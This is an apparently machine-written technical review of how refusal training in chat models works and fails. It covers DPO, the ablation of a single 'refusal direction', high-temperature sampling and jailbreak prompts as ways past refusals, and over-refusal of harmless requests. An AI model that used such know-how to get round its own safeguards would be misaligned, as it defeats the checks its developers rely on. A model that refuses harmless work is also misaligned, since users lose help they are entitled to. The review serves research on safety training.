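# Shallow refusal training and how sampling, jailbreak prompts and unfamiliar inputs get past it

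## How models are trained to refuse and how their answers are drawn

Refusal training teaches a chat model to decline certain requests, such as a request for help with a crime. Most companies that release chat models do some of it. A model that declines a request in plain English may still answer it if someone rewords it, translates it or asks many times. Some researchers think these failures have a common cause, which is that training leaves most of the model unchanged and adds a small mechanism, close to a single direction in the model's internal activity, that pushes the model towards refusing or helping.

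### From text to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token in the text the model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, and that vector starts the residual stream: one running vector per token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer makes two additions. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, so that the vector at the end of a question can carry something about the whole question. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time, then processes the result. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer that receives the stream $h$ passes on $h'$:

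$$\tilde{h} = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h' = \tilde{h} + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{h})$$

Because layers only add, whatever an early layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with an output vector for each token in its vocabulary. Each product is a score, or logit, $z_i$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

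$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The gap in log-probability between any two tokens is therefore the dot product of the final vector with a vector that is fixed for that pair. *MetaSteer* (2026) takes this identity from Raina and colleagues, and it underlies the theory of preference tuning as a single steering vector. Pushing the final vector along the fixed vector for "Sure" and "I" is enough to replace "Sure" with the "I" that begins "I can't help with that".

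### Two rounds of training

After pretraining on web text, a model only continues whatever text it receives. Developers then use supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model on example conversations, some containing refusals, and adjust its weights to make each token of the example answers more probable. Next, in preference tuning, they train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, shifting probability from the worse answer to the better one.

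Safety data makes up a small part of either round. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows the published recipe of Olmo 3, an open model, with 2.1 million supervised examples and then 150,000 preference pairs, covering chat, mathematics, instruction-following and other material. CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should decline, supplies about 11,000 of the examples and 2,200 of the pairs. Developers can also make refusal pairs from the model's own output. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, sampled three answers to each harmful prompt. When the samples included both a natural refusal and an unsafe answer, it paired them, with the refusal as the preferred answer and the unsafe one as the rejected answer.

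Early preference tuning trained a separate reward model on such pairs and then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced both steps with one loss function, the quantity that training pushes down:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{q(y_w)}{q(y_l)}\right)\right], \qquad q(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

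Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns an answer the probability $\pi_\theta$. A frozen reference copy, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning, assigns the same answer the probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The ratio $q$ is therefore the factor by which preference tuning has changed that answer's probability. The logistic function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how closely the model must stay to its reference, because with a larger $\beta$, a smaller shift in probability is enough to make the loss small.

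At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss on every pair is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of a refusal and halves that of the harmful answer, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(0.139)$, or about 0.63. Rafailov and colleagues also derived the gradient, which raises the probability of the preferred answer, lowers that of the rejected one, and gives most weight to pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order. ORPO, a related method, drops the reference copy and adds a preference term to ordinary fine-tuning.

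This loss compares the probabilities of whole answers, and any change to the weights that widens the gap between them lowers it. The loss doesn't specify which layers, directions or positions in the answer should change. Training could therefore plausibly produce a refusal control that depends on only a few of them, though the formula alone cannot show that it does.

Supervised fine-tuning can also teach a model to refuse, and in at least one well-documented model it contributed more to refusals than preference tuning did. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared the released checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. On SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should decline, the pretrained model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the rate to 3.0% in the Instruct version. DPO then raised it, and reinforcement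 learning brought it back down only to 3.9%. A refusal mechanism in a finished model may therefore predate preference tuning. The comparison does not show that DPO weakens refusal in general, because it covers one model family and one recipe, with different data at each stage.

### Drawing the answer

A model's output at each step is a list of probabilities, and a decoding rule turns the list into a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so (numerical noise aside) the same prompt gives the same answer every time. Sampling draws the token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Temperature, $T$, reshapes them first by dividing every logit by $T$ before the softmax:

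$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the answer to a harmful request can open with only three tokens: "I" (leading to "I can't") with logit 5, "Sure" with logit 2 and "Here" with logit 1. Greedy decoding always gives "I". Sampling gives "I" 94% of the time at $T = 1$ but only 74% at $T = 2$, although the model's weights and logits have not changed.

Two truncation rules cut off improbable tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p, or nucleus, sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling because the tail of the distribution holds tens of thousands of tokens that are each unlikely but together come up often enough to derail a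 text. A fixed $k$ handles this badly because the number of reasonable continuations can range from one to hundreds.

Truncation can protect a refusal, but a high temperature can undo that protection. With $p = 0.8$ in the example above, "I" alone reaches the threshold at $T = 1$, so the refusal is certain. If the software applies $T = 2$ before truncating, the probability of "I" falls below 0.8, so "Sure" is also kept and is drawn 18% of the time.

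### Finding a refusal direction and moving it

To look for refusal inside a model, researchers run harmful and harmless prompts through it, record the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position, and average each group. The refusal direction is the difference in means, $\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$. Dividing it by its own length gives a vector $r$ of length 1. Two interventions use it. Steering adds a multiple of it to the stream, and directional ablation removes whatever part of the stream lies along it:

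$$\text{steering: } h + \alpha r \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } h - (h \cdot r)\,r$$

Two dimensions are enough to show the effect, though a real stream has thousands. Let the harmful mean be (5, 3) and the harmless mean (1, 0). Their difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so $r$ = (0.8, 0.6). Steering the harmless mean with $\alpha = 5$ gives (1, 0) + (4, 3) = (5, 3), which is the harmful mean. Ablation subtracts $(h \cdot r)r$ from each mean. This is 5.8$r$ for the harmful mean and 0.8$r$ for the harmless mean, and both subtractions leave (0.36, −0.48). Later layers therefore no longer receive a difference in means at that point that could separate the two groups.

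In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this recipe to 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They averaged over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to get one candidate direction for each layer and position, then kept the candidate that did best on separate validation prompts. In tests with greedy decoding, the models largely stopped refusing a set of 100 harmful requests when the direction was ablated throughout the network, and they refused harmless requests from another set of 100 when it was added at the layer it came from. The paper also reported that an adversarial suffix, a string optimized to defeat refusal, suppresses the direction.

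The two tests together are stronger evidence than a correlation. Ablation shows that refusal in these models depends on the direction, and addition shows that the direction is enough to produce refusal. Arditi and colleagues left open whether the direction represents refusal or something like danger. Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose work *Minionese* (2026) summarizes, found separate directions for harmfulness, read at the end of the user's instruction, and for refusal, read at the tokens just after it. Under some jailbreak prompts (prompts written or optimized to get an answer the model was trained to refuse), the refusal disappeared even though the model still represented the request as harmful.

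### Counting harmful answers

Most experiments on refusal report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully. A model that refused everything would score zero, so careful evaluations also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The *Olmo 3* report (2025), for example, averages refusal accuracy on several harmful sets with results on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that look dangerous.

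A program usually labels each answer as a refusal or not. The crudest programs search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". They miss refusals worded unusually, and they count an answer as a refusal when the model apologizes and then complies. Because of these errors, Arditi and colleagues used a safety classifier alongside phrase-matching.

Better judges still disagree widely. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, scored 596 answers that people had already labelled. A classifier built for this task found 97% of the harmful answers, but 16% of the answers it flagged were harmless. Three general chat models, prompted to act as judges, found between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones. These figures imply an attack success rate of about 45% using the human labels, 53% using the classifier and 3% using the weakest chat model. The chat models were small and Gao did not tune their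 prompts, so better models or prompts would probably do better.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on the outputs of four models under five kinds of attack, and found that automated judges did barely better than chance. The test was hard because people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Their finding about repeated sampling is more worrying for research on refusal, because an attack that draws thousands of answers and counts one flagged answer as a success creates thousands of chances for a false alarm. On one small model, the sampling attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction for the judge's precision.

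### Three meanings of "shallow"

Researchers who call refusal training shallow can mean different things. They may mean that a few late layers carry refusal and the rest of the network hardly takes part. They may mean that refusal has a rank of about one, meaning that it needs only about one independent direction. Or they may mean, as Qi and colleagues (2025) argued, that training mainly changes the first few tokens of the answer. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) rely on this last claim in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* when they detect a coming refusal from its opening tokens.

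Any of these can be true without the others. One direction could arise in an early layer and affect every word of the answer. A late layer could use dozens of directions, and a mechanism spread across the whole network could still affect only the opening words. So evidence that refusal depends on a single direction is not evidence that it depends on late layers. Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of each network from their search, and the directions they chose ranged from layer 21 of 80 to layer 62 of 80.

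One direction may be enough to control refusal even in a model that represents it with several. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models, including refusals of requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 perpendicular. Steering along almost any of them raised refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, mostly to above 90%. Ablating the directions had more varied effects. Removing one computed from a single kind of refusal reversed 0% to 74% of the refusals in a mixed test set, depending on the direction and the model, while removing one computed from all 11 kinds reversed 70% to 87%.

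The thin-control account predicts that refusal can fail in three ways. Under random sampling, a refusal that depends on its first few words can fail when different words are sampled, and a single "Sure" may carry the answer past the point where training had much effect. A jailbreak prompt could succeed by leaving the refusal direction inactive, even if the model still represents the request as harmful. A request in an unfamiliar language or format might never activate the direction, because training linked it to more ordinary requests. This last failure does not require shallowness in any of the three senses, since even a refusal mechanism that spans every layer, uses many directions and governs the whole answer would not activate if nothing in training had connected it to that sort of input.

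## The claim that preference tuning adds one steering vector

The DPO loss doesn't specify which layers, directions and positions training will change. *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) argued that DPO moves the final residual-stream vector in nearly the same direction for every prompt, so the tuned model behaves like the old one with a steering vector added. The paper concluded that DPO changes how a model acts but barely changes what it represents. If that is right, and if the result carries over to refusal, then refusal is shallow because of the training method and not because of any one company's data.

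### One pair of tokens

The argument starts with two answers that are each one token long. The preferred token $w$ has output vector $e_w$, the rejected token $l$ has output vector $e_l$, and $h$ is the final vector of the residual stream. The softmax denominator is the same for both tokens and cancels, which leaves the dot product from the previous section:

$$\log \pi(w \mid x) - \log \pi(l \mid x) = z_w - z_l = \langle h,\, e_w - e_l \rangle$$

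Write $v = e_w - e_l$, and let $c$ be the same gap in the frozen reference model. The DPO loss for this pair, and its gradient with respect to $h$, are then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(u), \qquad u = \beta\,(\langle h, v \rangle - c), \qquad \nabla_h \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,(1 - \sigma(u))\,v$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the loss always pushes $h$ along $+v$, and the prompt affects only the strength of the push. With $\beta = 1$, the factor in front of $v$ is 0.5 at the start, when the two models agree, and 0.12 once the gap has grown by 2. Raina and colleagues inferred from this that all prompts share the same shift.

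An appendix to *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) contains an earlier form of the argument. It equates one step of gradient descent on a simplified preference loss with steering, using the learning rate as the coefficient. It also covers earlier layers, where the steering vector is $v$ multiplied by the derivative of the final vector with respect to that layer's vector, averaged over the training data. That derivative varies with the prompt, so even in this idealized setting, only averaging makes the push at an earlier layer the same for all prompts.

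### What the formula does not settle

The vector $v$ depends on which two tokens are being compared. A preference pair that sets "I" against "Sure" has a different $v$ from one that sets "The" against "Yes". *MetaSteer* includes this qualification and attributes the common direction to a further approximation. Raina and colleagues themselves noted that the combined update lies in the span of all these vectors and has low rank if the vectors cluster, which depends on the data. Refusal data probably favours clustering, because so many refusals open with the same few words.

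Real answers also have many tokens. Two answers to one prompt share a final vector only up to the point where they first differ. After that the model is reading a different text for each answer, with different final vectors and different softmax denominators, and nothing cancels. At a later position $t$ of the preferred answer, the loss pushes the final vector along

$$e_{y_t} - \sum_j p_j\, e_j$$

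which is the output vector of the next token minus the average output vector, weighted by the model's current probabilities. A 200-token answer therefore supplies up to 200 different directions. Raina and colleagues write of output vectors for whole completions without defining how to compute one.

A third gap is that training does not adjust $h$ directly. It adjusts weights, and $h$ moves as a result. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the final vector with respect to all the trainable weights. A small step of size $\eta$ on prompt $x$ then changes the final vector for another prompt $x'$ by

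$$\delta h(x') \approx \eta\,\beta\,(1 - \sigma(u))\; J(x')\,J(x)^{\top} v$$

The product $J(x')J(x)^{\top}$ depends on both prompts and generally changes the direction of $v$. The shift lies along $v$ only if the product is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and nothing in the loss ensures that. So the gradient at the last hidden state does not determine what the earlier layers learn.

The derivation also assumes the output vectors are fixed. If training can change them, it can widen the gap without moving $h$. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, analysed DPO when both $h$ and the output vectors can change. They found that the push along $v$ can favour tokens nobody preferred, because it raises the logit of every token whose output vector has a positive component along $v$. Suppose "No" is (3, 1), "Never" is (3, −1) and "Yes" is (−3, 2), where the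 first coordinate stands for negation. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" gives $v$ = (0, 2). The negation coordinates cancel, and a push along $v$ raises the logit of "Yes" twice as much as that of "No".

This happens in real models. When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" on a single prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. They then used DPO to try to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench. In over 70% of the preference pairs both answers were refusals, and the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose answers differed most, by a measure based on hidden vectors, raised the refusal rate instead. Pushing along an embedding difference therefore doesn't always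 push a model towards refusal, even when every preferred answer in the data is a refusal.

### Llama-2 before and after tuning

The measurements in *D-STEER* are stronger evidence than the derivation, but they concern a different vector. Raina and colleagues use one symbol, $v^\star$, for two things. In most of the experiments it is the average difference between the tuned and untuned models' final vectors, and in the conclusion it is $e_w - e_l$. They do not report the angle between the two. Writing $\bar{s}$ for the average shift keeps them apart:

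$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( h_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x_i) - h_0(x_i) \right)$$

The main model was Llama-2-7B, tuned with DPO on two datasets. OASST1 contains assistant conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked, and Anthropic's HH contains human choices between more and less helpful or harmless answers. The token embeddings stayed frozen and $\beta$ was 1, ten times the value in the earlier worked example. A larger $\beta$ holds the model closer to its reference, and this constraint may itself favour a simple shift.

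For each held-out prompt, Raina and colleagues measured the cosine between that prompt's shift and $\bar{s}$. The values peaked sharply between 0.92 and 0.96. Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so these shifts agree closely with $\bar{s}$, but they still leave room for other changes. At a cosine of 0.94, 88% (0.94²) of a shift's squared length lies along $\bar{s}$. The other 12% lies off that axis, in a component about a third as long as the whole shift (√0.12).

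They also stacked the shifts into a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how far the shifts extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The second value was typically less than a tenth of the first, both in Llama-2 and in a smaller model they call Mistral-1.3B. If the shifts are about equally long and the top direction coincides with $\bar{s}$, the two results together imply that no other direction can account for more than about 0.9% of the total squared length. The leftover 12% must then be spread over at least a dozen directions. "Nearly rank one" fairly describes the shift's size, but the shift also includes small changes in many other directions, which could matter for particular prompts.

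The pattern was clearest in layers 22 to 30 of Llama-2's 32. The difference is nearly one-dimensional in those layers, but earlier layers may have produced it, because the residual stream carries their output forward.

Two interventions tested whether the direction controls behaviour. Adding a multiple of the embedding difference to the untuned model's final vector raised its alignment score from an automated judge and reduced toxicity, up to a point beyond which the text drifted from the original request. Subtracting $\bar{s}$ from the tuned model's final vector brought every score close to the untuned model's. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because if each prompt's shift is nearly $\bar{s}$, then subtracting $\bar{s}$ gives nearly the old final vector, which the frozen output matrix must turn into nearly the old probabilities. The test does show that the off-axis third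 matters little to average scores. Raina and colleagues also computed the gradient at points on a grid around $h$ and found that it always pointed the same way, but this check could not have failed, because the formula guarantees that result for any fixed pair of tokens.

None of the scores measures how often the model refuses. Raina and colleagues do not compare $\bar{s}$ with a refusal direction or test the model with random sampling, jailbreak prompts or unfamiliar inputs. They rely on citations, some of them garbled, for their claims that DPO's effects are fragile and that other researchers have already undone DPO with a single subtraction. For example, they credit *Jailbroken*, a 2023 paper by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, to Jason Wei and a different set of co-authors. *D-STEER* provides evidence about the shape of a shift in activations, but none of its own about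 how refusals fail.

### Neurons that write toxic words

Studies of individual neurons seem at first to contradict the one-vector account. An MLP layer adds $\sum_i a_i o_i$ to the residual stream, where $o_i$ is neuron $i$'s output vector and $a_i$ is its activation, which depends on the text and scales that vector.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train GPT-2 Medium, a small model with 24 layers, on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Its toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights barely changed, with each set keeping a cosine similarity above 0.99 to its values before training, and the neurons that write toxic words were still there. DPO had shifted the residual stream so that it activated those neurons less. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the input weights of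 seven of them by ten, toxicity returned to 0.458. That edit requires access to the weights, so it shows that the ability to produce toxic text survived training but not that a prompt could recover it.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) measured how much of DPO's effect comes from toxic neurons. In four untuned models, they set the activations of selected neurons to their post-DPO averages and changed nothing else. The 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity accounted for between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. (An earlier workshop version, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, put the share at 31.8%.) The rest came from small changes across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of them added less along the toxicity direction and the others added more, for a net reduction.

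Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups, according to whether their output vectors pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before training. Copying over the changes in all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 Medium and Mistral-7B, and slightly less in the other two models. The comparison favours the four groups because it leaves out every neuron whose change increased toxicity.

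In the same experiments, Yang and colleagues also tested a single direction. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, to recognize toxic comments, then subtracted a multiple of its weight vector from the untuned models' final residual stream. The last column of the table, calculated from their toxicity scores, shows how much of DPO's toxicity reduction this achieved.

| Model | Toxicity before | After DPO | Share of reduction from 256 toxic neurons | Share from subtracting one vector |
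|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% | 63% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% | 50% |

One vector reduced toxicity far more than the toxic neurons did, though in Mistral it achieved only half the reduction that DPO did. A single vector may be able to do more than these figures show, because Yang and colleagues did not fit the probe to DPO's own shift and limited the vector's strength to keep the text fluent. But the results may not carry over fully to refusal, because these models were learning to continue a sentence politely rather than to decline a request, and suppressing swear words with one vector is easier than producing refusals.

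### How a spread-out change can have one direction

A weight change that touches every neuron can shift the activations along nearly a single line. Suppose 1,000 neurons each change their contribution by 0.01 along some axis and by 0.1 in a random perpendicular direction. Each neuron's change has a cosine of only 0.1 with the axis. The parts along the axis add up to 10, while the perpendicular parts mostly cancel, and their sum has a typical length of 0.1 × √1000, or 3.2. The combined shift therefore has a cosine of 0.95 with the axis, about what Raina and colleagues measured.

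Lee and colleagues found that preference tuning moved GPT-2's residual streams at layer 19 consistently in one direction across different prompts. They called this shift an offset. Most neurons' output vectors in earlier layers had moved in the opposite direction, but these changes still produced the offset because the activation function gives inactive neurons slightly negative activations instead of zero. Multiplying a negative activation by a change in the opposite direction gives a small push in the offset's direction, and many such pushes add up to the offset. This is the best evidence that a distributed weight change can produce a nearly one-directional shift in a real model, though Lee and colleagues showed the consistency in a plot and did not report a distribution of cosines.

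To produce the effect deliberately, Yang and colleagues picked the 55% of MLP neurons most aligned with the probe or its opposite. They changed each activation by 1%, down if the neuron's output pointed towards toxicity and up if it pointed away. This matched DPO's toxicity score in Llama-3.1-8B and beat it in the other three models, though text quality fell slightly. A single direction, the probe's, determined the sign of every change.

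So the neuron study and *D-STEER* can both be right. We therefore can't tell much from a one-dimensional shift in the last layers about how many weights changed, or where. Researchers still disagree about how widely the weights change. Sasaki (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, argued that DPO's updates are sparse because the gradients for the preferred and rejected answers partly cancel, and confirmed this on models of up to 9 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues found tiny changes almost everywhere, but either kind of update could produce an offset.

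Yang and colleagues suggested that because DPO spreads its effect so thinly, a small disruption anywhere in the network might bring the harmful behaviour back. They did not test this, and the opposite is just as plausible, because an effect shared among a hundred thousand neurons should survive damage to a few of them. They also measured every change against one probe. When they tried three toxicity directions in GPT-2 Medium, the same neuron could reduce toxicity along one and increase it along another, so measuring with a single probe may miss part of what DPO changed.

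Some direct evidence suggests that one direction is too few for training. *Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment* (2026) describes a form of DPO that searches only a small subspace and estimates the gradient from changes in the loss. Training was least stable when the subspace had one dimension, and adding a second only partly helped. Such gradient estimates are noisy, which could explain some of the instability, so the result is only weak evidence against the one-vector account.

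### One direction in different amounts

The cosine between two prompts' shifts depends only on their directions, so shifts that point the same way may still differ greatly in size. Raina and colleagues allow for this by writing the shift as $\alpha(x)\,v^\star$, where the amount $\alpha(x)$ depends on the prompt. This matters for refusal because a vector added in the same amount to every final state adds the same number to a given token's logit on every prompt. Such a vector can favour "I" over "Sure", but only by the same amount for harmful and harmless requests.

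Such a vector could still produce selective refusals if the untuned model already separated the two kinds of request. As an invented example, suppose the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Sure" is −1 on harmful requests and −6 on harmless ones. If the vector adds 3 to both gaps, they become 2 and −3, so under greedy decoding the model now refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones. If these are the only two tokens, sampling at $T = 1$ still gives "Sure" 12% of the time on the harmful requests. A harmful request in an unusual form whose gap starts at −4 would end at −1 and get an answer. A constant shift could therefore lead to the failures that the thin-control account predicts.

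Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) observed in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* that a constant vector is limited at the last layer. They used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors for reasoning tasks, and the last-layer vector worked mainly by making the answer more likely to start with a token such as "To" or "Step".

A constant vector added earlier in the network can produce behaviour that varies with the prompt. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B through an adapter in a single layer. The adapter could have used up to 64 directions, but the vectors it added at different tokens were nearly parallel, apart from possible changes of sign, even on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They then trained a fixed vector, added at the last token before the answer, to make the model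 choose risky options when a trigger appeared in the prompt and safe ones otherwise. It worked almost perfectly on held-out examples of the same kind. The vector changed the queries in later attention layers, which allowed the trigger to affect the result.

Wang and colleagues' result also suggests that the single direction may not be specific to DPO, since their adapters learned from ordinary examples rather than preference pairs. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) provides similar evidence. Training on a narrow subject biased the activations strongly enough for an AI agent to identify the subject, even when the fine-tuned model was compared with the model from before any chat training. Raina and colleagues did not measure the shift from supervised fine-tuning for comparison, so their cosines may reflect fine-tuning in general.

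Other measurements suggest that preference tuning does more than add a constant vector. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six preference-tuning methods to three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. They trained probes on the difference between the activations for a preferred and a rejected answer. A constant vector would cancel in that difference and leave the probe's accuracy unchanged. But accuracy fell in Llama-3.2 and Qwen3 after DPO and ORPO. They linked the fall to DPO rotating features that the original and tuned models share, and to ORPO weakening them.

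Sinha and colleagues' evidence is limited because the models had already had instruction training, the preference data covered general helpfulness, and ORPO damaged Llama-3.2, cutting its score on a conversation benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12. They also ran no interventions to test whether the rotated features affect behaviour. Still, the pattern differed between models and between methods, which a universal shift would not easily explain. In *MetaSteer*, too, the fit to a single direction depended on the behaviour. Across 150 concepts and six models, a linear vector captured broad changes, such as switching language or output format, better than it captured changes in how an argument develops. Refusal is perhaps closer to the broad changes, because it changes the whole answer.

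*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), which Raina and colleagues cite in support of their account, gives the most direct evidence on safety training. It found that the weight change learned in safety training acted through a few directions, with a large effect on unsafe inputs and almost none on safe ones. This pattern was clearest with stronger methods such as DPO. It fits a shift scaled by a prompt-dependent $\alpha(x)$ and contradicts the claim that the same shift applies to every prompt. Refusal would then depend at least as much on how the model computes $\alpha(x)$ as on the direction it multiplies, and *D-STEER* measures only the direction.

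## Where in the network refusal is stored and carried out

Raina and colleagues saw the one-directional shift most clearly in layers 22 to 30 of Llama-2's 32, though earlier layers may have produced it. Two experiments from 2026 tested more directly whether refusal depends on a few late layers, and their results seem to conflict. One team copied weights between models and found that the last few layers hold little of what makes a model refuse. The other swapped activations in running models and found the largest effects on refusal in late layers.

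### Copying weights from a tuned model

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) used pairs of models with the same architecture, one with safety tuning and one without. They copied some of the tuned model's weights over the matching weights in the untuned model and counted how often the hybrid refused.

The first pair (28 layers) is RealSafe-R1-7B and the reasoning model it came from, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, made the tuned model by supervised fine-tuning on 15,000 chains of reasoning that end in a refusal. The second pair (32 layers) is Llama-3.1-8B and a version with supervised safety tuning. Because both tuned models used supervised training, the experiment is evidence about refusal training in general more than about preference tuning. It is also unclear how else the two Llama models differ, because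 Zong and colleagues describe the tuned one as built on the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B but list plain Llama-3.1-8B as its partner.

They kept up to 30 harmful requests from each of three benchmarks (TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench), all of which the tuned model refused and the untuned one answered. The tuned model therefore starts at 30 refusals and the untuned one at 0. The table gives each hybrid's refusals out of 30 on the three benchmarks, in that order.

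| Weights copied | RealSafe pair | Llama pair |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP weights | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |
| All attention weights | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
| First five layers | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Middle five layers | 8, 2, 11 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Last five layers | 4, 2, 7 | 0, 0, 0 |
| First half | 8, 11, 10 | 18, 2, 10 |
| Second half | 9, 11, 18 | 0, 2, 0 |

MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as attention weights. The Qwen design has about seven times as many MLP weights as attention weights, and the Llama design has about four times as many. This difference could account for much of the gap in the RealSafe pair.

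The last five layers restored few refusals in one pair and none in the other, so they do not hold refusal by themselves, and neither does any other short stretch of layers. The middle five layers also restored none in the Llama pair, and on a larger set of 100 requests for the RealSafe pair, the first, middle and last five layers restored 8 refusals each. In the Llama pair, nearly all the effect came from the first half of the layers, but in the RealSafe pair the second half restored more of the 100 refusals (44) than the first half (24).

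Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) reported a precedent for the Llama result in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*. They copied the second half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct into its pretrained version. The hybrid answered questions more coherently but still did not refuse harmful ones.

### How strong the case for layers 8 to 11 is

Zong and colleagues narrowed the location down by dividing the MLP weights into blocks of four layers. Starting from the untuned model, they repeatedly added whichever block raised refusals most. They ran this search once for each pair and benchmark, and layers 8 to 11 came first in all six.

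In four searches the winning block beat the runner-up by a single refusal, such as 7 against 6 or 1 against 0. In the two SGXSTest searches, five of the seven RealSafe blocks tied at 3 refusals and every Llama block tied at 0, so Zong and colleagues broke the ties by counting other harmless answers. They also sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, so a rerun could reverse a one-prompt lead. The agreement between searches is better evidence than any single search. If all blocks were equally good and the searches independent, the same block would win all four untied searches about once in 450 tries. On the 100-request set, layers 8 to 11 led again, with 13 refusals against 11 for layers 20 to 23.

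In the Llama pair, however, refusal depends on several blocks together, so "concentrated" is too strong a word. Copied one at a time, the eight blocks restored 3 refusals in total on TwinPrompt, while all eight together restored 21. Adding the last block in the search, layers 20 to 23, raised the count from 12 to 21, the largest jump of the whole search. Copying more blocks can also restore fewer refusals. In the RealSafe pair, six blocks restored 24 refusals on TwinPrompt, and all seven restored only 19.

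The copied weights partly encode a general tendency to refuse. The RealSafe hybrid with all the tuned MLP weights refused 61 of the 100 harmful requests, but also 33 of 100 harmless ones that the tuned model had wrongly refused. Zhang and colleagues reported that RealSafe-R1-7B fully refuses 88.8% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 8.4% before safety training.

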